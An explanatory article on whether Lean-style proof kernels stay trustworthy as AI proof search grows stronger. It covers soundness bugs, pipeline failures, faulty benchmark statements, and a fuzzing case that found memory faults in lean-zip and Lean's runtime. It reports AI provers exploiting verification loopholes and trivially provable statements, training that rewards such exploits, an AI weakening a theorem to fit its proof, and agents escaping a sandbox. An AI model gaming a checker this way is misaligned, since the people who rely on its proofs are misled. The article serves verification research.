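# Do hardened proof checkers stay reliable as AI search grows stronger?

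## What a proof checker does and what it means to search against it

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language that a machine can check. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are two widely used examples. Mathematicians use them to confirm long arguments, and engineers use them to prove that programs meet their specifications. Because proof assistants can check proofs without a human reader, AI developers also use them to test proofs that a model writes in bulk, and they keep or reward the ones that pass.

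The kernel, a small component at the centre of a proof assistant, makes the final decision to accept or reject a proof. People often say it is the one component that no amount of AI search can fool. Following one short theorem through Lean shows what the kernel checks.

### From script to verdict

The theorem comes from Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of an introductory textbook on the system:

```
theorem test (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p
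```

Here `p` and `q` stand for any two propositions, `hp` is a proof of `p`, and `hq` is a proof of `q`. The part after the last colon is the conclusion, "p and q and p". It is a dull theorem, but it passes through the same stages as a deep one. A proof script for it takes two lines:

```
apply And.intro hp
exact And.intro hq hp
```

Each line is a tactic, an instruction for building a proof. The rule `And.intro` joins a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of "A and B". The first line applies this rule with `hp` as the proof of the left half, which leaves `q ∧ p` for the next line to prove.

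Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of the reference manual, sets out what happens to this text. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, and macros rewrite shorthand into more basic syntax. Then comes the elaborator, the large part of Lean that turns what a user or an AI wrote into a fully explicit expression in Lean's core logic. Tactics run inside the elaborator. They are metaprograms, meaning code that runs while a proof is under construction and can build proof terms or declarations directly, and any user can write new ones. For the theorem above, the elaborator's output looks like this when Lean prints it:

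```
fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, ⟨hq, hp⟩⟩
```

This is the proof term, a function that takes the two propositions and their proofs and returns a nested pair. Each pair of angle brackets stands for one use of `And.intro`. The elaborator has also filled in details that the printed form hides, such as which two propositions each `And.intro` joins. A longer script that spells out every subgoal produces exactly the same term, and the kernel receives neither script.

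The kernel receives a term and a claimed type. As Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* explains, Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof as a value of that type. Checking a proof is therefore a kind of type checking, much like what a compiler does when it rejects code that adds a number to a word. For our theorem, the kernel starts from `hq`, of type `q`, and `hp`, of type `p`. It infers that the inner pair has type `q ∧ p` and that the whole term has type `p ∧ (q ∧ p)`. It then compares this type with the statement, finds that they match, and accepts the theorem. Lean adds the theorem to the environment, the table of declarations that later proofs can use. If a faulty tactic had swapped the inner pair, the inferred type would have been `p ∧ (p ∧ q)`, and the kernel would have rejected the term.

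Acceptance is always relative to axioms. The command `#print axioms test` lists every axiom on which the theorem `test` depends, directly or through other theorems, and here the list is empty. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, which the developers regard as benign. Two other entries are warnings, according to Lean's *Axioms*. The entry `sorryAx` means that the theorem depends, directly or indirectly, on a `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal without proving it. The entry `Lean.trustCompiler` means that compiled code did a calculation and the kernel accepted the result without checking it. A careful user therefore checks both the verdict (in the usual editor, a pair of blue ticks beside the theorem) and the list of axioms.

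### Why checking is easier than finding

In our example, the kernel was given the whole term and only had to check that each piece fitted the next. Lean's developers keep this job small on purpose. The kernel does not work out missing arguments or run a separate test for whether recursive definitions terminate, because the elaborator must settle both beforehand. Someone searching for a proof has no term to start from. At each step they must choose among many lemmas and many ways to apply each, and most choices do not lead to a proof.

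In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a small open model trained to write Lean proofs, on 659 competition problems from PutnamBench. It solved 22 of them with 128 independent attempts per problem. That is about 84,000 attempts in total, all checked by machine. Stronger provers do better, but pairing a prover with a checker is attractive at any strength because the checker can recognise a proof even when the prover rarely finds one.

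Checking a proof is usually easy, but deciding whether two expressions are equal by definition can require the kernel to run a long computation. Lean's developers acknowledge that a crafted input can keep the type checker running forever, though they say they know of no case outside code written for that purpose. Even then, the checker doesn't accept anything false, because it never finishes.

The same asymmetry explains why the kernel can be small while the rest of Lean is huge. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing your own kernel, uses the usual name for this design, the de Bruijn criterion. However complicated the search for a proof is, it must end by producing a term in a small language, and a reader can ignore the search and rely on the program that checks the term. Tactics can therefore have bugs, because the kernel rejects any invalid term they produce.

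Engineers use "trusted base" to mean everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to prove what it appears to prove. In the kernel design, this should be a short list: the logic, the kernel that implements it, and the operating system and hardware underneath. According to the guide, this short list applies only to proofs that have been exported from Lean and checked separately, a qualification people tend to drop. Anyone who relies on a proof checked only inside Lean also trusts the parser, the elaborator and the rest of Lean. Even for an exported proof, the elaborator translated both the statement and the proof into the core language.

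### Why one contradiction is enough

Lean has a proposition named `False`, which by design has no proof. When Lean's developers call their logic consistent, they mean that no term of type `False` exists unless somebody adds an axiom to produce one.

A proof checker must not accept a proof of a contradiction, because any statement follows from one. In Lean the rule is `False.elim`, which takes a proof of `False` and returns a proof of whatever proposition the user names. Lean's documentation demonstrates this by declaring an axiom that `False` holds and then proving in one line that 2 = 5. The demonstration is harmless because the bad axiom shows up in the axiom list. A soundness bug is a flaw that lets a checker accept something its own logic does not allow, and the standard way to demonstrate one is to prove `False` without any suspicious axiom. Such a proof lets a user prove either the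 Riemann hypothesis or its negation in one line.

A kernel flaw can affect proofs in areas of mathematics unrelated to the part of the logic where it arose. For example, a bug in the handling of an exotic data type that no working mathematician would use can let someone make the checker accept a proof of any open conjecture in number theory, whether or not the conjecture is true.

### Search pressure and hardening

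Search pressure is the number and quality of attempts that somebody makes to get a checker's approval, including any training that rewards approval. A little arithmetic shows why both number and quality matter. Suppose each attempt has a probability ε of winning approval through a flaw. Then n independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

If ε is one in a million, a thousand attempts will almost certainly miss the flaw, and a million attempts will find it about 63% of the time. If ε is zero, the number of attempts makes no difference. Three sources of pressure act on different parts of this formula.

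Sampling raises n. Vamshi and Yang gave their provers between 16 and 256 attempts per problem, and they also tried something cleverer than independent attempts. Their program grows a tree of proof plans and repeatedly descends to the branch with the highest value of

$$Q(\text{branch}) + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\text{parent})}{N(\text{branch})}},$$

where N counts visits and Q is the average reward that earlier visits earned. One part of the reward is the share of attempts that Lean compiled without complaint; the other is a language model's rating of the plan. The square root sends the program back to neglected branches now and then. At 128 attempts per problem this raised the score from 22 to 36. But the formula contains nothing about *why* an attempt compiled. If a branch earned approval through a flaw, the search would return to it just as readily.

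Reinforcement learning raises ε itself, because developers adjust the model to produce more of whatever earned a reward. If a trick passes the checker, training makes it more likely in later attempts, whereas independent sampling leaves its probability unchanged. In theorem proving, the reward is typically a plain success signal on finished proofs, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes in its overview. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) writes it as a function g, with g(Y) = 1 if the response Y passes the Lean verifier and 0 otherwise. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that trained inside Lean on millions of problems and, for the hardest ones, continued training on millions of variants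 of the single problem it was trying to solve.

The remaining source is an agent that can read the checker's source code. Rather than finding a flaw by chance, it can look for a case the programmers overlooked and write a submission that exploits it. For that kind of search, ε per attempt is less informative than how well the agent reads code. In 2026, AI systems helped find soundness bugs in both Rocq and Lean. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm found a flaw outside the kernel, in Lean's string-slicing code, while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. The firm used the flaw to put blue ticks beside a nonsense proof of the theorem.

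The Lean reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This classification determines how much checking the proofs need and implies nothing about the model's intentions. The default is striking because Lean's everyday users mostly want protection from their own mistakes.

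Hardening a checker means fixing its known flaws and adding checks against unknown ones. Examples include moving to a patched release of Lean and rejecting any proof that depends on axioms beyond the standard three. In the formula, hardening lowers ε, while search raises both n and ε. Much of the disagreement is about whether hardening can reduce ε to zero or only make it low enough that the next generation of provers has to search harder.

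### Three claims about an accepted proof

"The checker can't be fooled" may mean any of three things, and arguments on this subject often slide from one to another.

The kernel claim is that the kernel accepts only valid derivations, so whatever it accepts follows from the axioms in use by the rules of its logic. A soundness bug makes this claim false for any kernel version that contains it.

The pipeline claim is that the whole checking pipeline reports only what the kernel accepted. A harness, meaning the scripts, sandbox, libraries and settings, passes each submitted file to the kernel and reports the verdict. The file is itself a program, since tactics can perform arbitrary actions on the machine that runs them. The nonsense proof of Fermat's theorem was a pipeline failure, because Trail of Bits state explicitly that the flaw was not a kernel soundness issue. Vamshi and Yang found another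 pipeline failure when a different model they tested, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, produced proofs that compiled and contained no visible `sorry` but still depended on `sorryAx`. After auditing the axioms, they struck out 4 successes at 32 independent attempts per problem and 8 at 128. With tree search the figures were 11 and 19. These counts are small, and the researchers decline to attribute the difference to the search procedure. Still, the number of false successes grew with the budget under both methods, and none required a kernel error.

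The meaning claim is that an accepted result is true in the sense its reader intends. Suppose someone formalises a conjecture about even numbers and mistypes the condition on n as "n > 2 and n < 2". No number satisfies that condition, so the theorem has a trivial proof. The kernel correctly accepts the proof and the pipeline correctly reports it, but a reader who thinks the conjecture is settled is wrong.

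Each claim can fail while the other two hold. The strictest procedure in Lean's manual uses Comparator, the developers' tool for checking untrusted proofs, and the manual lists what a user must still assume after running it. The kernel claim holds only if the logic is sound and the kernel implements it correctly. The pipeline claim holds only if Comparator's own code works and its sandbox is secure. The meaning claim holds only if whoever wrote the trusted statement wrote the right one.

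The dispute is over which of these claims still holds as search grows stronger. Defenders of the kernel hold that a small, exact checker gives search almost nothing to exploit, so stronger provers will produce more valid proofs and people will find and fix the few remaining flaws. Critics concerned with specifications reply that even a perfect kernel certifies only the formal statement, and that a strong enough search will find cases where that statement differs from what its author meant. Critics concerned with software reply that the kernel is only a small part of the system that produces a verdict on a submission. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of errors in Lean benchmarks, states their expectation that provers "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward."

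## The case that a small proof kernel withstands any amount of search

Defenders of the kernel rest their case on a short argument about sets. Fix a logic and its axioms, and let T be the set of statements that have a derivation in that logic. Let A be the set of statements that a particular kernel would accept if somebody submitted the right proof term. Suppose that A lies inside T, so that the kernel accepts nothing underivable. Now let any search submit any number of candidates, and let S be the set of statements for which it wins approval. Then

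$$S \subseteq A \subseteq T,$$

so S contains nothing underivable either.

That line doesn't include the number of candidates or the method that produced them, so the guarantee holds against random guessing, a model trained to produce whatever the kernel approves, and a hostile agent that can read the source code. The assumption sets ε to exactly zero in the formula for repeated attempts.

The assumption is also one-sided, since A can be much smaller than T. This helps people who write kernels, because they can reject any case they aren't sure is legal. A kernel that rejects a valid proof, or never finishes checking it, makes some extra work for the prover but lets nothing false through.

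In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base a programme for AI safety on this guarantee. They want powerful hardware to run only software that carries a machine-checkable proof that it meets a safety specification, and they expect AI systems to write both the software and the proofs. Nobody would need to trust those systems, because anyone could check the proofs with little computation on reliable hardware. They write that even the most powerful artificial general intelligence "can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem." This is right about T if the axioms are sound, but whether it is right about A depends on the program that checks the proofs.

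### From the ideal checker to a real one

Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, argues in his essay *Who Watches the Provers?* (March 2026) that real kernels can stay reliable under AI search. He says that a kernel is small enough to audit, gives deterministic verdicts, and has only finitely many bugs, and that attacks push kernels towards correctness. He also relies on independently written kernels to catch one another's mistakes.

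De Moura acknowledges the pressure from AI search. In *Lean* (2026), the slides for a talk he gave that same month, he quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that proof assistants must have no backdoors, because "reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors." Directly below the quotation, de Moura describes the kernel's soundness as AI safety infrastructure. He also calls machine-checkable proofs an "unfakeable evaluation metric".

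His example of a small kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust for Lean. It has under 5,000 lines, while Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, had more than 2.2 million in March 2026, at least 440 times as many. One person can read all of nanoda and so gain a reason to trust the checking of everything in Mathlib. But a short program can still be wrong, and an auditor has to notice what is missing as well as what is there. Until July 2026, nanoda lacked a check on the type name in one kind of term, according to a postmortem by Lean's developers, which skybrian excerpted on the discussion site Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

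A kernel is deterministic, so it gives the same file the same verdict every time, and resubmitting a rejected file gains nothing. If a judge instead passed a bad proof at random one time in a hundred, someone who submitted the same bad proof 500 times would get it through at least once with probability $1-0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%. Determinism also makes a successful attack easy to study, since anyone with the file can rerun it, trace the fault and keep the file as a permanent test. But it helps the attacker too, because a file that gets through once will get through on every machine that runs the same version of the kernel.

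The argument from finitely many bugs is that stronger search helps make a kernel more reliable. A kernel is a short, fixed text, so it can contain only so many mistakes. Each successful attack exposes one, and once the developers correct it, one fewer remains. Stronger provers find the remaining mistakes sooner, so the developers can correct them sooner.

Repairs can eventually rid a small kernel of bugs only if they remove bugs faster than they add them, the kernel stays roughly the same program in the meantime, and whoever finds a flaw tells the developers. A researcher who derives `False` publishes the result, but a model that gets a bad proof accepted during training is simply rewarded, and the flaw remains unless somebody reads the proof. Even if all these conditions hold and the number of bugs is finite, developers don't know what that number is. After fixing nine flaws, they can't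 tell from that record whether a tenth remains.

### Why a better prover changes only the order

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, make the set argument more exact by comparing two events from 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in October OpenAI released more than seven hundred AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs. Kang and Kim argue that both events came from the same kind of loop, in which a statistical proposer suggests candidates (attacks in one case, proofs in the other) and a verifier settles each one by a finite check. People regard the first event as a failure and the second as a success because they want a different kind of statement to be true in each case.

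An existential statement, or Σ₁ statement, claims that at least one object passes a check that always finishes. An example is "The decimal expansion of π contains six nines in a row". The nines start at the 762nd decimal place, which anyone can confirm by computing the digits. The number 762 is called a witness, and one witness is enough to prove the statement.

A universal, or Π₁ ("pi-one"), statement is a claim that every object passes such a check, such as "Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes." A single even number that fails would refute this statement, but only a proof could establish it, however many numbers pass.

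"This statement has a proof" is Σ₁, with the proof as its witness. Kang and Kim's Proposer Independence result is about such statements. Let R(a, w) be a check that always finishes, where a is a problem and w is a candidate answer. In theorem proving, a is a statement and R(a, w) holds when w is a proof of a. Let Y be the set of problems for which some w passes, which here is the set of theorems. A proposer is any program that produces a sequence of candidates for a. The loop tests these in order up to some budget, returning "yes" at the first success and "no" if every candidate tested fails.

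Kang and Kim prove that every "yes" the loop returns is correct, whichever proposer supplied the candidates. They also prove that if no program can decide which problems have an answer, the loop returns "no" for infinitely many problems that do have one. This limit applies to theorem provers because provability is undecidable for any consistent theory with standard axioms and enough arithmetic.

The proof of the limit is by contradiction. If the loop gave a wrong "no" on only finitely many problems, a program could check a table of those problems first and run the loop on everything else. That program would decide membership of Y correctly every time, which contradicts the assumption that no program can.

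The proof requires only that the proposer be a program that always produces its next candidate. It therefore applies both to a program that lists every possible text in order and to a model trained on every proof ever written. The trained model will find far more theorems within a given budget because it changes which candidates arrive first, but a correct verifier accepts the same candidates in either case.

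This argument assumes that the verifier computes R. If the kernel has a bug, it computes a different relation, R′, and Proposer Independence still holds, but for R′. A "yes" then correctly indicates that the flawed kernel accepted a candidate, but the proof may be false. Candidate order and search strength do no harm when the kernel is correct, but when it is flawed they can determine whether a false proof is found and how soon.

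### One proof and every proof

How can anyone tell which sort of kernel they have? "This proof is valid" takes one finite check. "This kernel accepts only valid proofs" is a claim about every input:

$$\forall p\,\forall \sigma\,\forall s\;\bigl(\text{the kernel accepts } p \text{ for } \sigma \text{ within } s \text{ steps} \;\Rightarrow\; p \text{ proves } \sigma\bigr).$$

The claim that the kernel is sound is a Π₁ statement, with the same form as "no input lets a program escape from this sandbox". A single file that the kernel wrongly accepts would refute it. So although the kernel's verdicts are mathematical, the claim that it is sound is a security claim. Kang and Kim say directly that it is the same kind of claim as the safety of any other program.

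Testing can't settle a claim of this kind. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public scoreboard for Lean checkers, runs each checker on a suite of valid and invalid proofs. It ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, and then by speed, which is the right order. A checker with a clean score has handled every proof in the suite correctly, but it could still fail on the next one. Kang and Kim recall Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 remark that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence.

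In this argument, assurance is all or nothing, and a statement has it only when a derivation is available. That is stricter than most engineering practice. A kernel that strong provers have attacked for a year without success surely deserves more confidence than one released yesterday. But that record is evidence about the provers that have tried so far, and the argument is about stronger ones.

A real computer with n bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so in principle a person could verify the universal claim by checking every state. Kang and Kim accept the principle but deny that it helps, because n runs to billions. In one of de Moura's examples, an AI system translated zlib, a compression library, into Lean. It then proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, at every compression level and for every file smaller than $2^{30}$ bytes. The number of such files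 is finite but has about 2.6 billion digits, so no test suite will ever cover them all.

The zlib proof can cover every case because it doesn't check them one by one. The usual method, as Kang and Kim describe it, is to find an invariant, a property that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad outcome. For a kernel, a natural choice would be "every theorem in the environment has a derivation". This holds for an empty environment, and the hard part is proving that no declaration the kernel accepts can break it. Undecidability means that no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but a particular kernel may still have such a proof.

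Without such a proof, the assumption that A lies inside T rests on audits and past tests, and it has sometimes been false for actual kernels. In July 2026 Lean's developers issued two fixes within a week, in Lean 4.32.1 and Lean 4.32.2, each for a bug that could let a malicious metaprogram get a proof of `False` past the kernel. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and allows that a "new and monstrous bug" could turn up tomorrow.

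### What a proof of safety still depends on

Tegmark and Omohundro hope for machine-checked proofs that particular programs are safe. Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before such a proof guarantees anything about the system people actually run. Three of them also apply to any formal proof in mathematics.

| Condition | What can happen if it fails | Also needed in mathematics? |
|---|---|---|
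| The verifier is sound | The verifier accepts something that is not a proof | Yes |
| The theory is consistent | The proof is valid, but the statement is false | Yes |
| The mathematical definitions are adequate | The statement is true, but it does not mean what its author intended | Yes |
| The model matches the deployed system | The model is safe, but the real system is not | No |

A proof of `False` could come from an unsound verifier or an inconsistent theory, and people easily confuse the two. The developers wrote of the flaw behind Lean 4.32.2, in the postmortem that skybrian excerpted, "This is an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory." The proof was invalid in Lean's logic, but the program failed to reject it. Programmers can fix such a bug in an hour, as they did here after it was reported. An inconsistency in the logic would be far worse, since even a perfect kernel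 would then correctly accept a proof of `False`.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the kernel's theory can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. A stronger theory can, but then we need a reason to trust the stronger theory. Consistency is still enough to guarantee that any safety claim the theory proves is true. Suppose the theory proves that a program is safe, but the program is not. Then some input makes the program misbehave after finitely many steps. The theory can prove that this run occurs, so it also proves that the program is unsafe, which makes the theory inconsistent. The same argument applies to every Π₁ statement.

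Kang and Kim think this dependence is worth accepting. Each new program comes with its own universal claim, supported only by its own tests, whereas "the theory is consistent" is a single claim that every proof shares and that logicians have examined for a century. De Moura's case is most defensible when it rests on the same reasoning. A kernel's soundness is also a universal claim that testing has not settled, but it is one claim about one short program. Every user's proofs depend on that program, so every attack on it tests it for all of them. This is a strong reason to concentrate trust in a kernel, but it doesn't show that the kernel withstands any amount of search.

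The condition that the model matches the deployed system comes from security. Kang and Kim illustrate it with the sandbox from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July. Its testers treated the package registry as a channel for fetching packages, but an agent could also make the real registry send requests to other servers. A valid proof about the testers' model would not have prevented the escape. A theorem about the zeta function has no such gap, because it doesn't describe a deployed system. But mathematics is not entirely exempt, because the checker runs as a compiled program on a real machine, and a proof that its kernel is correct would be a proof about a model of that program.

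De Moura grants the condition on definitions. In his slides, he calls the formal statement "the trust anchor" and says that reading it and confirming it says what was meant "remains the human job". The October manuscripts show how much that job involves. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI's catalogue of formal proofs includes a claim that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and the catalogue lists its own review status as unchecked. Somebody still has to read the definitions and decide whether the function and the region in the file are the ones number theorists mean.

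## The case that formal statements remain open to exploitation

The argument that no search can fool a sound kernel is about formal statements. Readers usually care about something else, such as a conjecture in a journal or the behaviour of a program, which somebody has to translate into the formal language before any proof begins. The kernel can't check the translation because it never receives the original. Naskręcki (2026), in *VIASM Mini-Course · Hanoi 2026 · Lecture 6*, notes that translating a statement discharges no proof obligation. Lean rejects a translation with a type error but lets a user state anything well-formed, however little it has to do with the original.

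A specification gap is a difference between a formal statement's literal meaning and what its author meant. Some gaps make a statement harder or impossible to prove, while others make it easier. A search can exploit the gaps that make it easier, because a prover rewarded for finished proofs will find the easy proofs whether or not anyone intended them to be easy. In *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, Dougherty and von Hippel complain that much of the enthusiasm for AI and formal verification presumes "formal = slopless".

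### How a statement goes wrong

The examples below come from *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, in which Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited the problem sets that researchers use to score Lean provers.

The mistyped condition on even numbers was an invented example of contradictory hypotheses, and real benchmarks contain subtler ones. One olympiad problem concerns an infinite periodic word of a's and b's whose smallest period is N. An early version of the benchmark CombiBench expressed "smallest" by saying that no natural number below N is a period. Zero is a natural number below N, and shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so Lean counts 0 as a period of every word and the hypothesis can never hold. The auditors print a model's proof that derives the contradiction in a few lines without using the combinatorics.

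Another problem is to prove that if the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version didn't require the 997 points to be distinct. If they are all in the same place, there is only one red point, so the statement is false and no prover can solve it.

A missing condition can also make a theorem easy. In a problem from the benchmark FormalMath, a sequence satisfies

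$$\sum_{d \mid n} a_d = 2^n$$

for every positive n, and the task is to show that n divides $a_n$. The Lean version left out "positive", so the hypothesis also covers n = 0. Lean's library gives 0 an empty set of divisors, which makes the sum 0, while $2^0$ is 1. The hypothesis now implies 0 = 1, and a real exercise in number theory has a one-line proof.

**A definition that means something else.** "What is the smallest integer n such that 1/2 < n/9?" has the answer 5, and one benchmark states it like this:

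```
theorem omni_theorem_2926 : IsLeast {n | 1/2 < n/9} 5
```

Lean treats these numbers as natural numbers, so division rounds down. This makes 1/2 equal to 0 and keeps n/9 at 0 until n reaches 9. The theorem is therefore false, because the least n that meets the condition is 9. Subtraction of natural numbers also stops at 0. In one FormalMath problem, M is the set of numbers $a^2+1$ and N is the set of numbers $b^2-4b+5$, for positive integers a and b. M lies strictly inside N under ordinary subtraction. With Lean's subtraction, N no longer contains 1 and 2, and it lies strictly inside M instead.

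A formal statement can be trivially true even when the theorem it is meant to express is not. One textbook exercise is to prove that every group of order 312 has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is one whose size is the largest power of p that divides the size of the group.) The intended solution takes p = 13 and counts subgroups. The Lean version doesn't require p to be prime, so a proof can take p = 1. The subgroup then contains only the identity element, and that subgroup is normal in every group.

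### What the benchmark audit found

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman wrote checkers as Lean metaprograms and ran them on 10,318 statements from 13 released versions of five benchmarks. When a checker finds a suspicious expression such as a/b, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that b isn't zero, and it reports the expression only if that attempt fails. Other checkers look for numbers that refute the theorem or for a contradiction among its hypotheses. All the checkers together produced 4,833 findings.

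| Type of finding | What happens in Lean | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Division by something that may be zero | a/0 is 0 | 1,518 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers | 2 − 3 is 0 | 796 |
| Function used outside its domain | The square root of −1 is 0 | 540 |
| Integer division | 1/4 is 0 | 538 |
| Axiom in the problem file | A prover can cite it as a known fact | 199 |
| Counterexample | The statement is false | 79 |

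The rows don't add up to the total, because one statement can trigger several checkers and the table leaves out some smaller categories. Most findings are warnings. The auditors checked 55 by hand, and 42 were real faults.

The auditors report machine-checkable certificates for 398 findings, but half of these (199) are axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench. The 13 versions also include copies and revisions of the same problems, so one bad statement can count several times. FormalMath gives a cleaner figure, with 141 certified findings on 5,560 statements, or about 2.5%. At least 55 of those findings are counterexamples, which show that a statement is impossible to prove rather than easy.

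These checkers can't check whether a formal statement captures what a problem means, so the auditors also asked language models to compare the English with the Lean. On 92 problems with known labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the faults, but only 30% of the faults it flagged were real. It did worst on clear problems that had been mistranslated. Newer models may do better, though the auditors still want a human to make the final decision.

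Faulty statements can make a prover's score too low or too high. The auditors gave two small provers 20 problems that were unprovable as written, and neither solved any. After the auditors corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak inflate scores. When the auditors replaced the benchmark ProofNet with a version that people had corrected by hand, the provers' pass rates fell. An average score can hide both effects because they partly cancel.

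In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu make a similar complaint about headline pass rates. They propose that every reported score pass separate tests for a faithful proof, a matching statement and a problem that isn't vacuous.

### Stronger search on a fixed set of statements

For a fixed set of statements that other people wrote, better provers will mostly produce more trustworthy results, even if they exploit more faults.

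Suppose that a benchmark has 1,000 statements, of which 30 are faulty and trivially provable. A weak prover solves those 30 and 2% of the 970 sound ones, which is 19.4 on average. About 61% of its successes are then spurious. A strong prover that solves half of the sound statements has 485 real successes and the same 30 spurious ones, so its spurious share is about 6%. In general, if a fraction f of the statements is faulty and a prover solves all of these and a fraction s of the rest, the spurious share is

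$$\frac{f}{f+(1-f)\,s},$$

which falls towards f as s approaches 1.

The weak prover might miss some of the faulty statements. If it found only 10, they would make up 34% of its successes. The strong prover would then have three times as many spurious successes, but they would still be a much smaller share of its total. The number of spurious successes can't exceed 30, no matter how long a prover searches.

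This supports the kernel's defenders, but researchers don't stay with a benchmark once provers do well on it. If they move to 1,000 harder statements, 30 of them again trivial, and the strong prover solves 2% of the sound ones, the share of proofs that are spurious returns to 61%. The prover's strength matters relative to the difficulty of the problems it is working on. A genuine proof of a famous open problem is unlikely almost by definition, so a sudden success there deserves more suspicion than one on a homework exercise.

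For example, Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved the Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 on its own. That version turned out to be weaker than the question Erdős had intended, and according to the auditors, nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The proof exploited the fault but also revealed it, because it was suspiciously short for an Erdős problem and people looked more closely. A long proof of a slightly weakened statement would not have raised the same suspicion.

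### When the prover also writes the statement

The limit of 30 disappears once the searching system supplies the statements. Suppose that it drafts several Lean versions of each problem, tries to prove them all, and submits whichever proof succeeds. If each draft independently has a 3% chance of being trivially provable, then twenty drafts include at least one such statement with probability

$$1-0.97^{20} \approx 46\%,$$

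and a hundred drafts with probability of about 95%. This is the formula for repeated attempts on a flawed checker, except that ε now measures bad translations, and no repair to the kernel can reduce it. Drafts from one model would tend to share their mistakes, so the true figures would be lower, but they would still rise with the number of drafts.

Selection has the same effect even if the system never tries to write a faulty statement. A system that searches a large pool of conjectures and reports the ones it can prove will report too many faulty ones, because those are the easiest to prove. Training can make this worse, because developers who reward a model for every accepted proof also reward whatever drafting habits led to provable statements. The kernel's verdict can't be used to distinguish an accurate translation from one that is just easier to prove.

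De Moura takes a more hopeful view of the same arrangement in his essay *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). A designer describes a property, and the AI turns it into a formal statement, then either proves it or finds that the specification needs revision. He says wrong assumptions appear as proof obligations that nobody can discharge. He also writes that "A proof cannot be gamed", because it covers all inputs.

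He is right about errors that make a statement false, like the 997 points. Nobody will prove that theorem, and the failed attempts may lead somebody to the missing condition. But an error that makes a statement too weak only makes it easier to prove, so there may be no failed attempts to investigate. And if the AI may revise the statement after each failure, it will tend to move towards a statement it can prove.

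The theorem about lean-zip, an AI-written Lean version of zlib, includes a limit of $2^{30}$ bytes, which is a small example of an AI adjusting a statement to suit its proof. De Moura explains that the AI, working without guidance, chose a bound that was enough to complete the proof, and that a human engineer would probably remove it. The change did little harm because the bound is plainly visible in the theorem, but the next such change might be inside a definition, where readers could more easily miss it.

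### What the lean-zip theorem left out

Lean-zip's theorem requires only that decompression undo compression, so a program that copied its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it. Lean-zip also passed zlib's existing tests, which such a program would fail, but the theorem was meant to provide better evidence than tests. A more serious omission for security is that the theorem covers only data produced by lean-zip's own compressor, not the other data an attacker will send.

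In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan tested what happens then, as he describes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He removed the theorems and documentation from the code, so that claims of correctness wouldn't lead a Claude agent to stop searching for faults. He also removed the links to the original C library, so that the agent could attack only the Lean version. He then gave the agent the code and tools for fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 attack files by hand, modelled on past vulnerabilities in zlib. After 105,823,818 executions it had found two faults, and a 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header could trigger either.

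One fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, the part that reads ZIP headers. It took the size from the header and tried to allocate that much memory without first checking the size against the length of the file. A tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program, which is a denial-of-service flaw. The `unzip` program does make this check. Lean-zip's proofs cover compression and decompression, but nobody had stated any theorem about the parser.

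The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime asks for 24 + n bytes of memory, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It does the sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps round to zero at $2^{64}$. If the header claims the largest possible size, then

$$24+(2^{64}-1)=2^{64}+23\equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}},$$

and the runtime sets aside 23 bytes. It then reads up to $2^{64}-1$ bytes from the file into that space, and whatever doesn't fit overwrites the memory next to it. Attackers often use overflows of this kind to take control of a program. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4 up to that month, and a fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan wrote.

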